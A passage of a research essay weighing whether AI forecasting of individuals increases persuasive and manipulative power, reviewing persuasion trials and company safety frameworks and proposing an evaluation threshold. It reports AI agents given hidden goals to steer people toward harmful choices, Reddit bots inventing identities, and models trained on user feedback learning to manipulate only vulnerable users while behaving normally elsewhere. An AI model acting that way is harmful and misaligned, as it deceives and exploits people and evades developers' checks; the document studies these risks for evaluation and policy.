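people, where p is the average share who donate and d is the difference between the groups. If a forecast raises that share from 20 to 22 percent, n is 16 × 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 0.02², or about 6,600 people per group. A rise from 20 to 25 percent would need only about 1,100.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds would be cheaper than measuring what they do, but might not show whether an AI influenced their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behavior.

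### Trials that changed what the AI knew

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind. More than 42,000 people in the UK took part and gave 76,977 responses. (The paper originally gave 76,977 as the number of participants, and a February 2026 correction fixed this.) People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

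Some models received personal information in one of three ways. The simplest was a prompt containing the person's first rating and their written explanation of it. The second was training on conversations labeled with this information and nine facts such as age, gender and party. The third used a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply would change the person's view. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted change. In the personalized version, the reward model also received the person's details.

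Overall, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes usually did more:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in open-source models | 2.32 |
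| The same, in leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Newer instead of older post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Testing the reward model comes close to the ideal experiment, since the model uses a forecast of someone's response to decide what to say to them. But even the ordinary version read the conversation so far, including all the person's messages, so some of its 2.32 points may have come from predicting the individual. Hiding those messages from the reward model would show how many.

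Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect of personal information as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way. But as in the earlier example of sorting people between two messages, the effect could also be small because people differ a lot and the models couldn't tell who would respond better to which message. The poor scores of most digital twins make this explanation hard to dismiss.

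Hackenburg and Margetts had already encountered this problem in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Political messages that GPT-4 tailored to a reader's attributes were no more persuasive than its untailored ones, even when it used more attributes. The researchers suggested that the best argument might be the same for everybody, or that GPT-4 might have misjudged what people in each group believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, later that year, they denied having shown that personalization fails and quoted their earlier remark that the result might be a lower bound.

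The best-known evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people had short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received basic facts about the participant, which Gizmodo lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent who had none. GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4 percent of the cases where they differed, which Gizmodo misreported as GPT-4 being 64.4 percent more persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was not statistically significant.

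Testing whether the personal facts made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported this difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds of reaching a given level of agreement by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −2.9 to +127.6 percent and a p-value of 0.07. If half of the participants would have reached that level without personalization, this estimate implies that about 60 percent would have reached it with personalization, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 percent.

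After the correction, the two studies conflict much less. The smaller study's results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one, and the larger study's estimate is small and precise. If the benefit really was bigger in the debates, the format may be the reason. People in the *Science* study exchanged an average of seven turns with the AI. It could get information about them from what they wrote, so a profile gave it less that was new. A debater who has to open with a prepared case might benefit more from knowing the audience.

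Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) included the wrong-person check in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six short charity appeals on a page. Some appeals were written for the person's own group, some for a contrasting group, and some were generic. People could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Appeals written for the contrasting group drew smaller donations in one experiment, with 658 people, and appeals written for the person's own group drew larger donations in the other, with 642.

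The wrong profile was extreme, though. An older, religious, right-leaning man would see appeals written for young, nonreligious, left-leaning women. A stranger picked at random would usually have more in common with him, so the penalty probably overstates the effect of an ordinary mistake. The experiment also tests knowledge of groups, which any marketing department has, rather than knowledge of individuals.

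*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that used much more intimate data. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In about half of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn. People moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

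But when the researchers gave the model the measurements, they also told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In a pilot study, that instruction alone changed the replies only slightly, so a larger change evidently depended on the measurements. Nobody checked whether these had to be the person's own. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, and that blunter style could have persuaded people. Giving the model another participant's heart rate would separate the effect of accurate measurements from the effect of the style.

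### Trials that show influence but don't isolate prediction

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted political attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly recruited online workers did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

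In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Individual prediction probably explains little of this lead. The AI could adapt to what people wrote, but it used the same strategy with everyone, supplying information, and no experiment varied the information it had about them. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and tied with the coached debaters. After they accounted for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer clearly differed, so there was no clear lead left to attribute to better insight into people.

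The largest study of manipulation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model tried to steer participants' decisions about public policy, finance or health, and participants could then back their decisions with money. Some versions of the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, while others had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

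The model changed both people's beliefs and their behavior, but it was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often. The groups differed in the model's instructions and in whether people talked to it, so the study doesn't test whether knowing someone makes it easier to manipulate them.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave the AI information about each person's personality traits, but they gave it to all three versions they tested. They assigned 233 people to one of three GPT-4o agents for advice on shopping or emotional problems. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

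In the shopping scenarios, about 60 percent of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative agent, compared with 28 percent with the helpful one (the abstract gives 36). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42 and 13 percent. The list of strategies made no clear difference. Since the helpful agent had the traits too, the gap shows the effect of the hidden goal, not of the traits. The choices were also hypothetical, so bad ones had no real consequences for the participants.

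Phishing trials measure something closer to a crime. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people who had agreed to join a study without knowing it was about phishing. For one group, an AI searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile, and used it to write an email. In that group, 54 percent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12 percent clicked on the link in ordinary phishing emails.

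The increase from 12 to 54 percent may not be due entirely to personal information, because the ordinary emails also differed in who wrote them and how well. Isolating the profile's effect would require the AI to write some emails from a stranger's profile and some from none. A later project by Heiding and the news agency Reuters did not make this comparison. Its AI-written emails targeted older people in general, and about 11 percent of the 108 older volunteers clicked on links in them.

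None of these trials has all the parts of the ideal experiment:

| Study | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | Personal information or none | Stated attitudes |
| Salvi and colleagues | Personal information or none | Stated agreement |
| Caffier and colleagues | Right, wrong or no group profile | Gifts of up to 10 cents |
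| Wei and colleagues | Body measurements plus an instruction to use them | Stated attitudes |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personal information, author and quality of the email | Clicks on a link |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, experts | AI or human persuader | Stated attitudes, gifts of up to £1 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Instructions to the AI, or no AI | Stated beliefs, commitments of money |
| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden goal or none | Hypothetical choices |

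### Whether general arguments make prediction unnecessary

A good deal of evidence supports the view that the same facts persuade almost everyone. If so, an attacker doesn't need to know anything about Maria. In the study of expert persuaders, AI's lead held on all 10 political issues and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that conversations with four models, which argued the same side with everyone, raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

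Even a general method needs testing. Chen and colleagues tried the *Science* study's instruction to supply information and found that it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, lowering its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. But an attacker can discover this by trying both instructions on anybody, without knowing anything about the eventual target.

An argument that works in nearly every group can still fail to persuade many people. In the experiments with expert persuaders, 48 percent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Some of the other 52 percent might also have changed their minds if the AI had known what mattered to them.

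A persuader who can make more arguments may also have less need to predict which one will work. Suppose there are ten arguments, each person would find exactly one of them convincing, and each argument would convince a tenth of the population. A persuader with time for only two arguments convinces 20 percent of people by picking at random. With a forecast that ranks the right argument in the top two for half the population, the persuader convinces 50 percent. A persuader with time for all ten convinces everybody, with or without a forecast.

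This may be why personal information added so little in the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar idea as one possible reason more claims persuade better, since a longer list is more likely to contain whatever the person is most receptive to. They could test this by giving personal information to the version of their AI that had to write short, slow messages. If this explanation is right, the information should help that version more than it helps one that can make 37 claims.

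Many attacks are more like the short version. A phishing email has only a subject line and a few sentences, and a second attempt may put the target on guard. Similarly, an offer can't include every possible price. The trials that compared results with and without personal information all tested arguments or appeals. None tested prices or threats, where predicting what a particular person would accept could help much more.

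Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that the main obstacle is getting people's attention, and that persuading them is easy by comparison. Researchers paid the people in these trials to talk. AI beats world champion debaters, but it saves campaigns only a modest amount. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

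If attention is the obstacle, though, prediction might be more useful than the conversation trials suggest, since it could help an attacker write a subject line that Maria will open or find the people who will reply. The phishing trial was the only one that measured whether people responded to an unexpected message, and it had by far the largest gap between personalized and ordinary messages, even if personalization explains only part of that gap.

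*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, October 2026), an assessment for the research organization Forethought, tries to weigh the experiments against what has happened outside them. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a median human and a median professional. The experiments suggest it is higher, but they are contrived, and AI persuasion doesn't seem to be having the effects one would expect from a tireless professional available to everyone. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments.

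That is a reasonable judgment about AI's influence so far, but weaker evidence about its ability to persuade. A persuader that few people have tried to use, or that can't get anyone's attention, will have little visible effect however good it is. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* likewise reports little evidence that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change.

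### What brief conversations with strangers leave out

People who think prediction matters can reply that these trials leave out the conditions in which it would help most. A ten-minute conversation with a stranger about tax policy is very different from a year of daily contact with someone who has Maria's messages and knows what she fears.

Long acquaintance could increase influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A single conversation also leaves a lot of room for more influence, because its effect fades. In their September 2026 follow-up, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after a median of 10 months, and no effect on a new donation was detectable after about 4.5 months. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would prevent this fading,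 though fraud only requires the effect to last until the victim has transferred the money.

An assistant that someone has used for many months may influence them because they trust it rather than because it predicts them well. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a trial in which everyone uses the same assistant for the same length of time. At the end, the assistant would recommend something to each user, choosing its wording with a forecast based on either that user or a different one, assigned at random. The researchers could not swap the assistant's whole memory, because users would notice if it asked about someone else's children.

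Private data is easier to test, and the existing evidence is mixed. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, without telling the users they were part of an experiment. As Linch recounts, the accounts did better than about 98 percent of human users, partly by inventing identities such as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. The researchers abandoned the study after an outcry. In their draft, comments tailored to traits an AI had inferred from a user's posting history succeeded about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for untailored comments.

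Linch uses this case to argue that laboratory trials understate AI persuasion, because ethical researchers don't let their models lie in this way. That seems right, but the comparison between tailored and untailored comments suggests that the lies and the general quality of the writing mattered much more than the personal information. As in the *Science* study, the tailoring relied mostly on broad characteristics such as age and politics. No trial has given a persuader a record of how the same person responded to similar requests before, which is the best predictor of what people will do.

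Exploitable weaknesses are the hardest possibility to rule out, because an average effect can hide them. Suppose personal information makes no difference to 98 percent of people and adds 21.5 percentage points for the other 2 percent. The average gain would be 0.43 points, which is what the *Science* study found. Nothing in that study suggests that the gain was so concentrated, but the average doesn't rule it out. The subgroups in the study of expert persuaders don't rule it out either, since a vulnerable 2 percent could be scattered across all of them.

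Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that made people easier to manipulate. In the shopping scenarios, people with low self-esteem were more likely to shift to harmful options. The same seemed true of unemployed people and those who trusted AI more, but these results fell short of statistical significance. With 233 people and many possible traits, these findings are worth following up but too tentative to guide the choice of victims.

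A model can learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone asking it to predict their behavior. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training chat models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as a therapy chatbot. When only 2 percent of the users rewarded manipulative answers, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

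A simple example shows why training can produce this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative answer earns 1 point from them but loses 1 point with anyone else, while an ordinary answer earns 0. Manipulating everyone earns an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while manipulating only the vulnerable users earns 0.02. Training rewards even this tiny advantage over behaving well, and a developer who checked a hundred random conversations would expect to see manipulation in only two. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

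The simulated users made their susceptibility fairly obvious in what they wrote, which real people may not. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is evidence that training on user feedback can make a model tell people what they want to hear, but not that the model had picked out the users who were easiest to influence.

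Researchers could test this with the fake phishing emails that many employers already send their staff as training, since letting an AI exploit vulnerable people would be unethical. A company could have an AI choose which email each employee gets. For some employees, the AI would use their own record of past clicks. For others, it would use a randomly chosen colleague's record, and the rest would get whichever email had fooled the most people overall. The test would measure real clicks without anyone losing money, and a large company would have enough employees to show whether any extra clicks came from everyone or from a vulnerable few.

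## Deciding whether to treat individual prediction as a dangerous capability

Nobody has run a trial to measure how much influence someone gains from a better forecast of one person. AI companies and legislators still have to decide what to test for, and several have published lists of the abilities or risks that worry them most. Some of these lists include manipulation. None of the main ones has a separate entry for predicting individuals, though parts of that ability fall under other headings.

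### What the existing lists contain

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an early list of nine dangerous capabilities, drawn up by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. Its entry on deception includes "making accurate predictions about the effect of a lie on a human". Persuasion and manipulation is a separate entry, as is political strategy, which includes the "social modelling" needed to gain power among many competing actors.

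Predicting how a lie would affect Maria means predicting her response to it, which is harder than predicting her choices. A manipulator could also use other predictions about her. For example, a seller who works out that Maria would pay $80 needs a good forecast but doesn't have to lie to her.

Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, off their list of dangerous capabilities, even though these abilities help with many of the harms they had in mind. Predicting people could reasonably be included or left out, because con artists depend on it, but so do teachers, nurses and anyone trying to write a tactful email.

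Other lists group capabilities differently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts many malicious uses of deception under persuasion and manipulation, and discusses a model's deception of its evaluators separately. Under that scheme, predicting how a lie would affect Maria would probably count as part of manipulation.

Google tests specifically for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold in September 2025, and the current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and this could reasonably add to the expected amount of severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

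This wording leaves out several harmful uses of prediction. A fraud ring could have a model rank 10,000 people, and its members could then phone the top 500 themselves, so the victims would never interact with the model. A negotiator could also ask a model for the lowest price Tom would accept, without Tom ever interacting with the model.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human control. It has none for manipulation, although most of the harm a forecaster could do to Maria would be of this kind.

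Google can test a model at any stage of development, but it schedules its checks for new capabilities after post-training runs. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, notes that versions count as the same model if their base capabilities come from the same original training run. A base model and its chat version would therefore normally count as one. This makes sense when the chat version is more capable, but Google could miss an ability that post-training weakened.

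Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation testing, covering threat models, elicitation and testing by outsiders.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it that April, although recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Persuasion isn't among the framework's research categories either, which cover abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in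 tests, that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Individual prediction would probably fail the novelty criterion, because con artists have long sized up their victims and advertisers have profiled customers for decades. It might also fail the requirement that the danger be immediate or irreversible, since fraud usually harms people one at a time and gives banks and police a chance to respond.

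Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework, though other companies' frameworks also lacked it at the time. He also rejected the general approach of defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail. This disagreement is also central to individual prediction, because several paths to harm are easy to describe but nobody has measured how much prediction would contribute to any of them.

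Fortune (2025) reported a second criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This could be the more serious omission for individual prediction, because fine-tuning on human choices can add abilities that the released model lacks.

OpenAI's rules may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the Preparedness Framework to classify the Astra model's hacking ability.

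In 2025, Anthropic left persuasion out of the thresholds in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough yet. The policy is one of twelve company policies covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Anthropic has tested several 2026 models for their ability to run influence campaigns, so a company's thresholds don't show everything it tests for.

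The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to naming individual prediction. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, including through personalized targeting. But a company could test whether its model writes messages that look well tailored to a particular person without checking whether the model's predictions about that person are right.

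### What the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI in the EU. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

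That list covers far fewer vulnerabilities than an attacker could look for. Suppose a company uses a model to find that Maria gives in whenever someone makes her feel guilty. Susceptibility to guilt isn't an age, a disability or an economic situation, so exploiting it would probably be illegal only if a court considered the technique itself manipulative. Charging her $80 because a model predicts she would pay it might fall under neither ban.

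Article 5 bans one kind of individual prediction, regardless of how it is used. Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The two bans on manipulation let companies make forecasts and restrict only certain ways of acting on them.

The EU's ban on using AI to exploit people lets regulators fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. This may deter a gambling company, but it is unlikely to deter a fraud ring, which is already breaking the law and may be outside the EU. A test of how well a model predicts individual behavior can show before release what the ring could do with it, while the developer can still add safeguards or keep the parameters private.

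A high score on the test wouldn't mean that a company had violated Article 5, because releasing a base model that predicts people's weaknesses very well doesn't necessarily violate it. A company could also violate Article 5 with a crude trick that involves no prediction.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining someone's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. A forecast causes neither until someone uses it, and the use may be good. If a doctor uses a forecast to choose the explanation of a treatment that Maria will understand best, Maria can make a better-informed decision. A test of individual prediction can therefore show that a model would be useful to a manipulator, but not that the model manipulates anyone.

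### The case for building models that predict people

Binz and colleagues want models that predict human behavior more accurately, including people's mistakes and how individuals differ. They suggest psychiatrists could train with simulated patients, teachers could design lessons using simulated students, and governments could see how people might respond to a policy before adopting it.

These uses need different kinds of prediction. A government choosing between two pension rules mostly needs to know the average response and how much responses vary. A trainee psychiatrist needs a simulated patient who behaves consistently but need not copy any real patient. Personalized teaching depends most on individual prediction. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, by adding the numerators and the denominators. A tutor that predicts the same student will say 1/4 plus 1/5 is 2/9 can choose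 a problem that exposes the mistake, such as 1/2 plus 1/2, where the student's method gives 2/4, or one half.

Prediction can also protect the people an attacker would target. A bank could rank its customers by how likely they are to fall for a scam, then warn the ones at the top or delay their unusual transfers. A fraud ring would want the same ranking, but the bank has better data to make it with. CSIS recommends that every dangerous-capability test also check whether the ability strengthens defense, as individual prediction clearly could.

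These benefits put researchers' goals in conflict with safety. Binz and colleagues call for post-training methods that preserve base models' accuracy at predicting people and keep the convenience of a chat model. If developers manage this, tests of chat models will understate the ability less. But anyone with a chatbot account, including an attacker, could then make forecasts that currently require a base model.

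Current post-training may therefore be an unintended safeguard. It isn't a strong one, since many base models are public and chat models predict some kinds of choices better than base models do. A developer relying on it would have to check that a good prompt or a little fine-tuning doesn't undo it.

Developers of closed models could reserve a more human-like version for approved users, such as medical schools, as some already do with their models' more dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. This would preserve much of the benefit, although a small school or a tutoring start-up might struggle to get approval. Restricting access this way wouldn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't control who uses them.

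### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

Another approach is to prevent models from learning about people's weaknesses. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Skladany (2025) proposes "datarails", laws that would ban research in behavioral economics and neuroscience from AI training data. The ban would cover loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain), anchoring (the influence of an initial number on later estimates), and studies of how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Safeguards on a model's output have to block every harmful answer, which is close to impossible, while datarails would reduce the harmful knowledge the model can draw on.

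Filtering training data has worked for some dangerous knowledge. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a small model's training data. The model still showed little knowledge of the subject after a good deal of further training on it, and its other abilities weren't noticeably worse.

Evidence of human weakness is almost everywhere, whereas instructions for growing a pathogen appear in a limited number of technical documents. A model could learn that people hate losses from product reviews, divorce advice or a novel about a gambler, even if it had never seen the term "loss aversion". Dezfouli and colleagues' small networks learned to predict people from records of their choices alone, well enough for another program to exploit the predictions. A ban on research papers would leave other sources of such records untouched, including a shop's sales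 data.

Users could also restore the missing research by pasting a chapter on anchoring into the prompt or, with an open-weight model, by training it on whole textbooks. A ban in one country would not bind developers in another.

A model without this research would also help defenders less. It would be worse at explaining to Maria why "only two left at this price" makes her want to hurry, and less useful to the psychiatrists and teachers Binz and colleagues have in mind.

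Researchers could test the proposal by training two small models on data that differ only in whether they include the banned research, then comparing how well the models predict real people's choices. If they did equally well, the ban would have removed the vocabulary of manipulation but not the ability to predict what people will do. That result seems more likely, but nobody appears to have run the test.

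### Three ways to treat the ability

A developer could give individual prediction a category of its own, with a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. It could instead measure the ability as part of its manipulation testing, as an early warning that a model may be getting more useful to manipulators. Or it could not track the ability at all. Each choice depends on different assumptions:

| | Own category | Early-warning measure | No tracking |
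|---|---|---|---|
| How severe the harm is | Prediction could itself make severe harm feasible | Prediction could contribute to severe manipulation | The harm is small, or slow enough to deal with later |
| What AI adds to existing profiling | A large advantage | Little so far, but perhaps more later | Little |
| What testers must measure | Prediction and its effect on influence | Prediction, using stored records | Nothing |
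| Cost to legitimate use | Safeguards could block tutors and researchers | Almost none | None |

The case for severe harm is still weak. Shevlane and colleagues' examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and war between states. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. Many victims never report their losses, but even if better predictions doubled the reported total, the increase would be far below hundreds of billions. Political manipulation, or finding an official who would betray a government, could do more damage. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI's success in persuasion experiments had carried over to the real world, and individual prediction is only one possible part of persuasion.

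The decision also depends heavily on what AI adds to existing methods. Google's framework measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, which is a useful standard here because that world already contains customer databases and statistical models. In tests on survey data, a ridge regression made better use of people's records than a language model did. Language models have a clearer potential advantage where the records are messy, such as years of private messages, but researchers have barely tested this. The same potential exists where an attacker has no data on how people respond to a new kind of request, although models have generally done poorly in that situation.

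CSIS's approach shows what a developer would need to know before creating a separate category. For a fraud ring, the harmful outcome is stolen savings. The ring already has callers, phone numbers and a script, and is limited by the callers' time. A good ranking of potential victims would let it find more victims per hour, though the ring would still have to get past the bank's checks. Nobody has measured how many more victims it would find than with the lists and software it uses now, so any threshold would be a guess.

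A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider what other models can already do. Under its framework, Google counts the added risk of releasing a model as probably low if an equally capable model with few safeguards is already public. By this reasoning, restricting one company's chat model would achieve little unless that model predicted people much better than the base models already public.

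In one respect, individual prediction is easier to test than persuasion. Linch thinks humanity understands AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. One reason is that persuasion tests need live participants, and ethical researchers can't try to cause them serious harm. Evaluators can test prediction on choices that people have already made, without influencing anyone. They can use the same records to test every version of a model, including the base model and fine-tuned copies, as long as the records stay out of the training data.

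This makes the early-warning measure the best choice for now. It takes few resources, doesn't interfere with the work of a tutor or a psychiatrist, and would give developers a record of how the ability changes from one model to the next. A separate category would require developers to restrict a broadly useful ability before anyone has shown that it adds much to an attacker's existing tools.

Developers can easily ignore a warning that doesn't commit them to anything, so they should decide in advance what score would lead to further tests. Publishing the scores could help a fraud ring choose the best model to download. A developer could avoid this by sharing detailed results only with regulators and other evaluators, though researchers already publish similar comparisons of open-weight models. Someone who thinks language models will never predict individuals much better than ordinary statistics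 can reasonably prefer to spend the money on testing persuasion directly.

The strongest reason to move to a separate category later would be the release of open-weight models that were much better at predicting individuals. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it would need to set the threshold before release.

### What a threshold might look like

Neither a prediction score nor a trial of influence is enough by itself to justify restrictions. A developer could combine them by running the prediction test first, since it takes fewer resources, and using the score to decide when a trial of influence is necessary.

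Here is a hypothetical rule, with invented numbers. The evaluator first tests the best available version of the model on people and kinds of situation that were not in its training data, then calculates

share of ceiling = variation in deviations captured ÷ test-retest ceiling

A result of 40 percent or more leads to a trial like the fundraising experiment proposed earlier. The trial compares appeals based on a forecast for each person with appeals based on a forecast for people in general. The model reaches the threshold if personal forecasts raise the share of people who agree by at least 3 percentage points.

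| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in deviations captured | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Test-retest ceiling | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of ceiling | 20% | 48% | 54% |
| People who agree, general forecast | no trial | 20% | 20% |
| People who agree, personal forecast | no trial | 21% | 24% |
| Result | No further action | Early warning only | Threshold reached |

Models B and C have similar prediction scores, but only Model C's forecasts give the persuader much more influence. Model B might be good at predicting things that don't affect which appeal works. For comparison, the digital twins that Toubia and colleagues built captured about 9 percent of the ceiling, and the ridge regression captured about 25 percent. Neither would have led to a trial.

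Even a gain of 3 percentage points would mean 30,000 more people agreeing for every million approached. Whether that is severe depends on what they agree to. A developer would need to set a lower limit on the gain for handing over life savings than for giving a dollar to charity.

The rule could raise a false alarm for several reasons, including chance. With 3,000 people in each group and about a fifth of them agreeing, the measured gain has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A model with a true gain of 2 points would reach the threshold about one time in six, and a model with a true gain of 4 points would miss it equally often.

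A high share of the ceiling can also be misleading when the ceiling is low. If people answer some questions almost at random, the ceiling might be 10 percent. A model could then reach half the ceiling while explaining only 5 percent of the variation. The evaluator should report both the share of the ceiling and the share of the variation explained. Questions whose answers are nearly given in a person's records can also inflate the score.

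A real gain may not matter to the decision if existing software already provides most of it. If Model C adds 4 points but forecasts from an ordinary regression add 3.5, releasing Model C gives almost nothing new to an attacker who has the regression. The trial should therefore include a group whose appeals are based on forecasts from the best older method.

False reassurance is harder to prevent, because the trial tests only whether forecasts help someone choose what to say, and a fraud ring may care more about whom to call. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.2 more than doubled the ring's victims, but it explains only 4 percent of the variation. With a ceiling of 61 percent, as in Twin-2K-500, that is about 7 percent of the ceiling, far too little to lead to a trial under this rule. An evaluator worried about fraud would need a different test, such as counting how many of the most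 susceptible people appear among the model's top 500.

The result may not apply to other people or situations either. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries, and between public policy, finance and health. A model might fall below the threshold when it is used to ask Americans for donations but exceed it when it is used to give financial advice in India.

A small average gain might also hide large effects on a few vulnerable people. The official score will be too low if an attacker has better records than the evaluator had, or a fine-tuned copy of the model that the evaluator didn't test.

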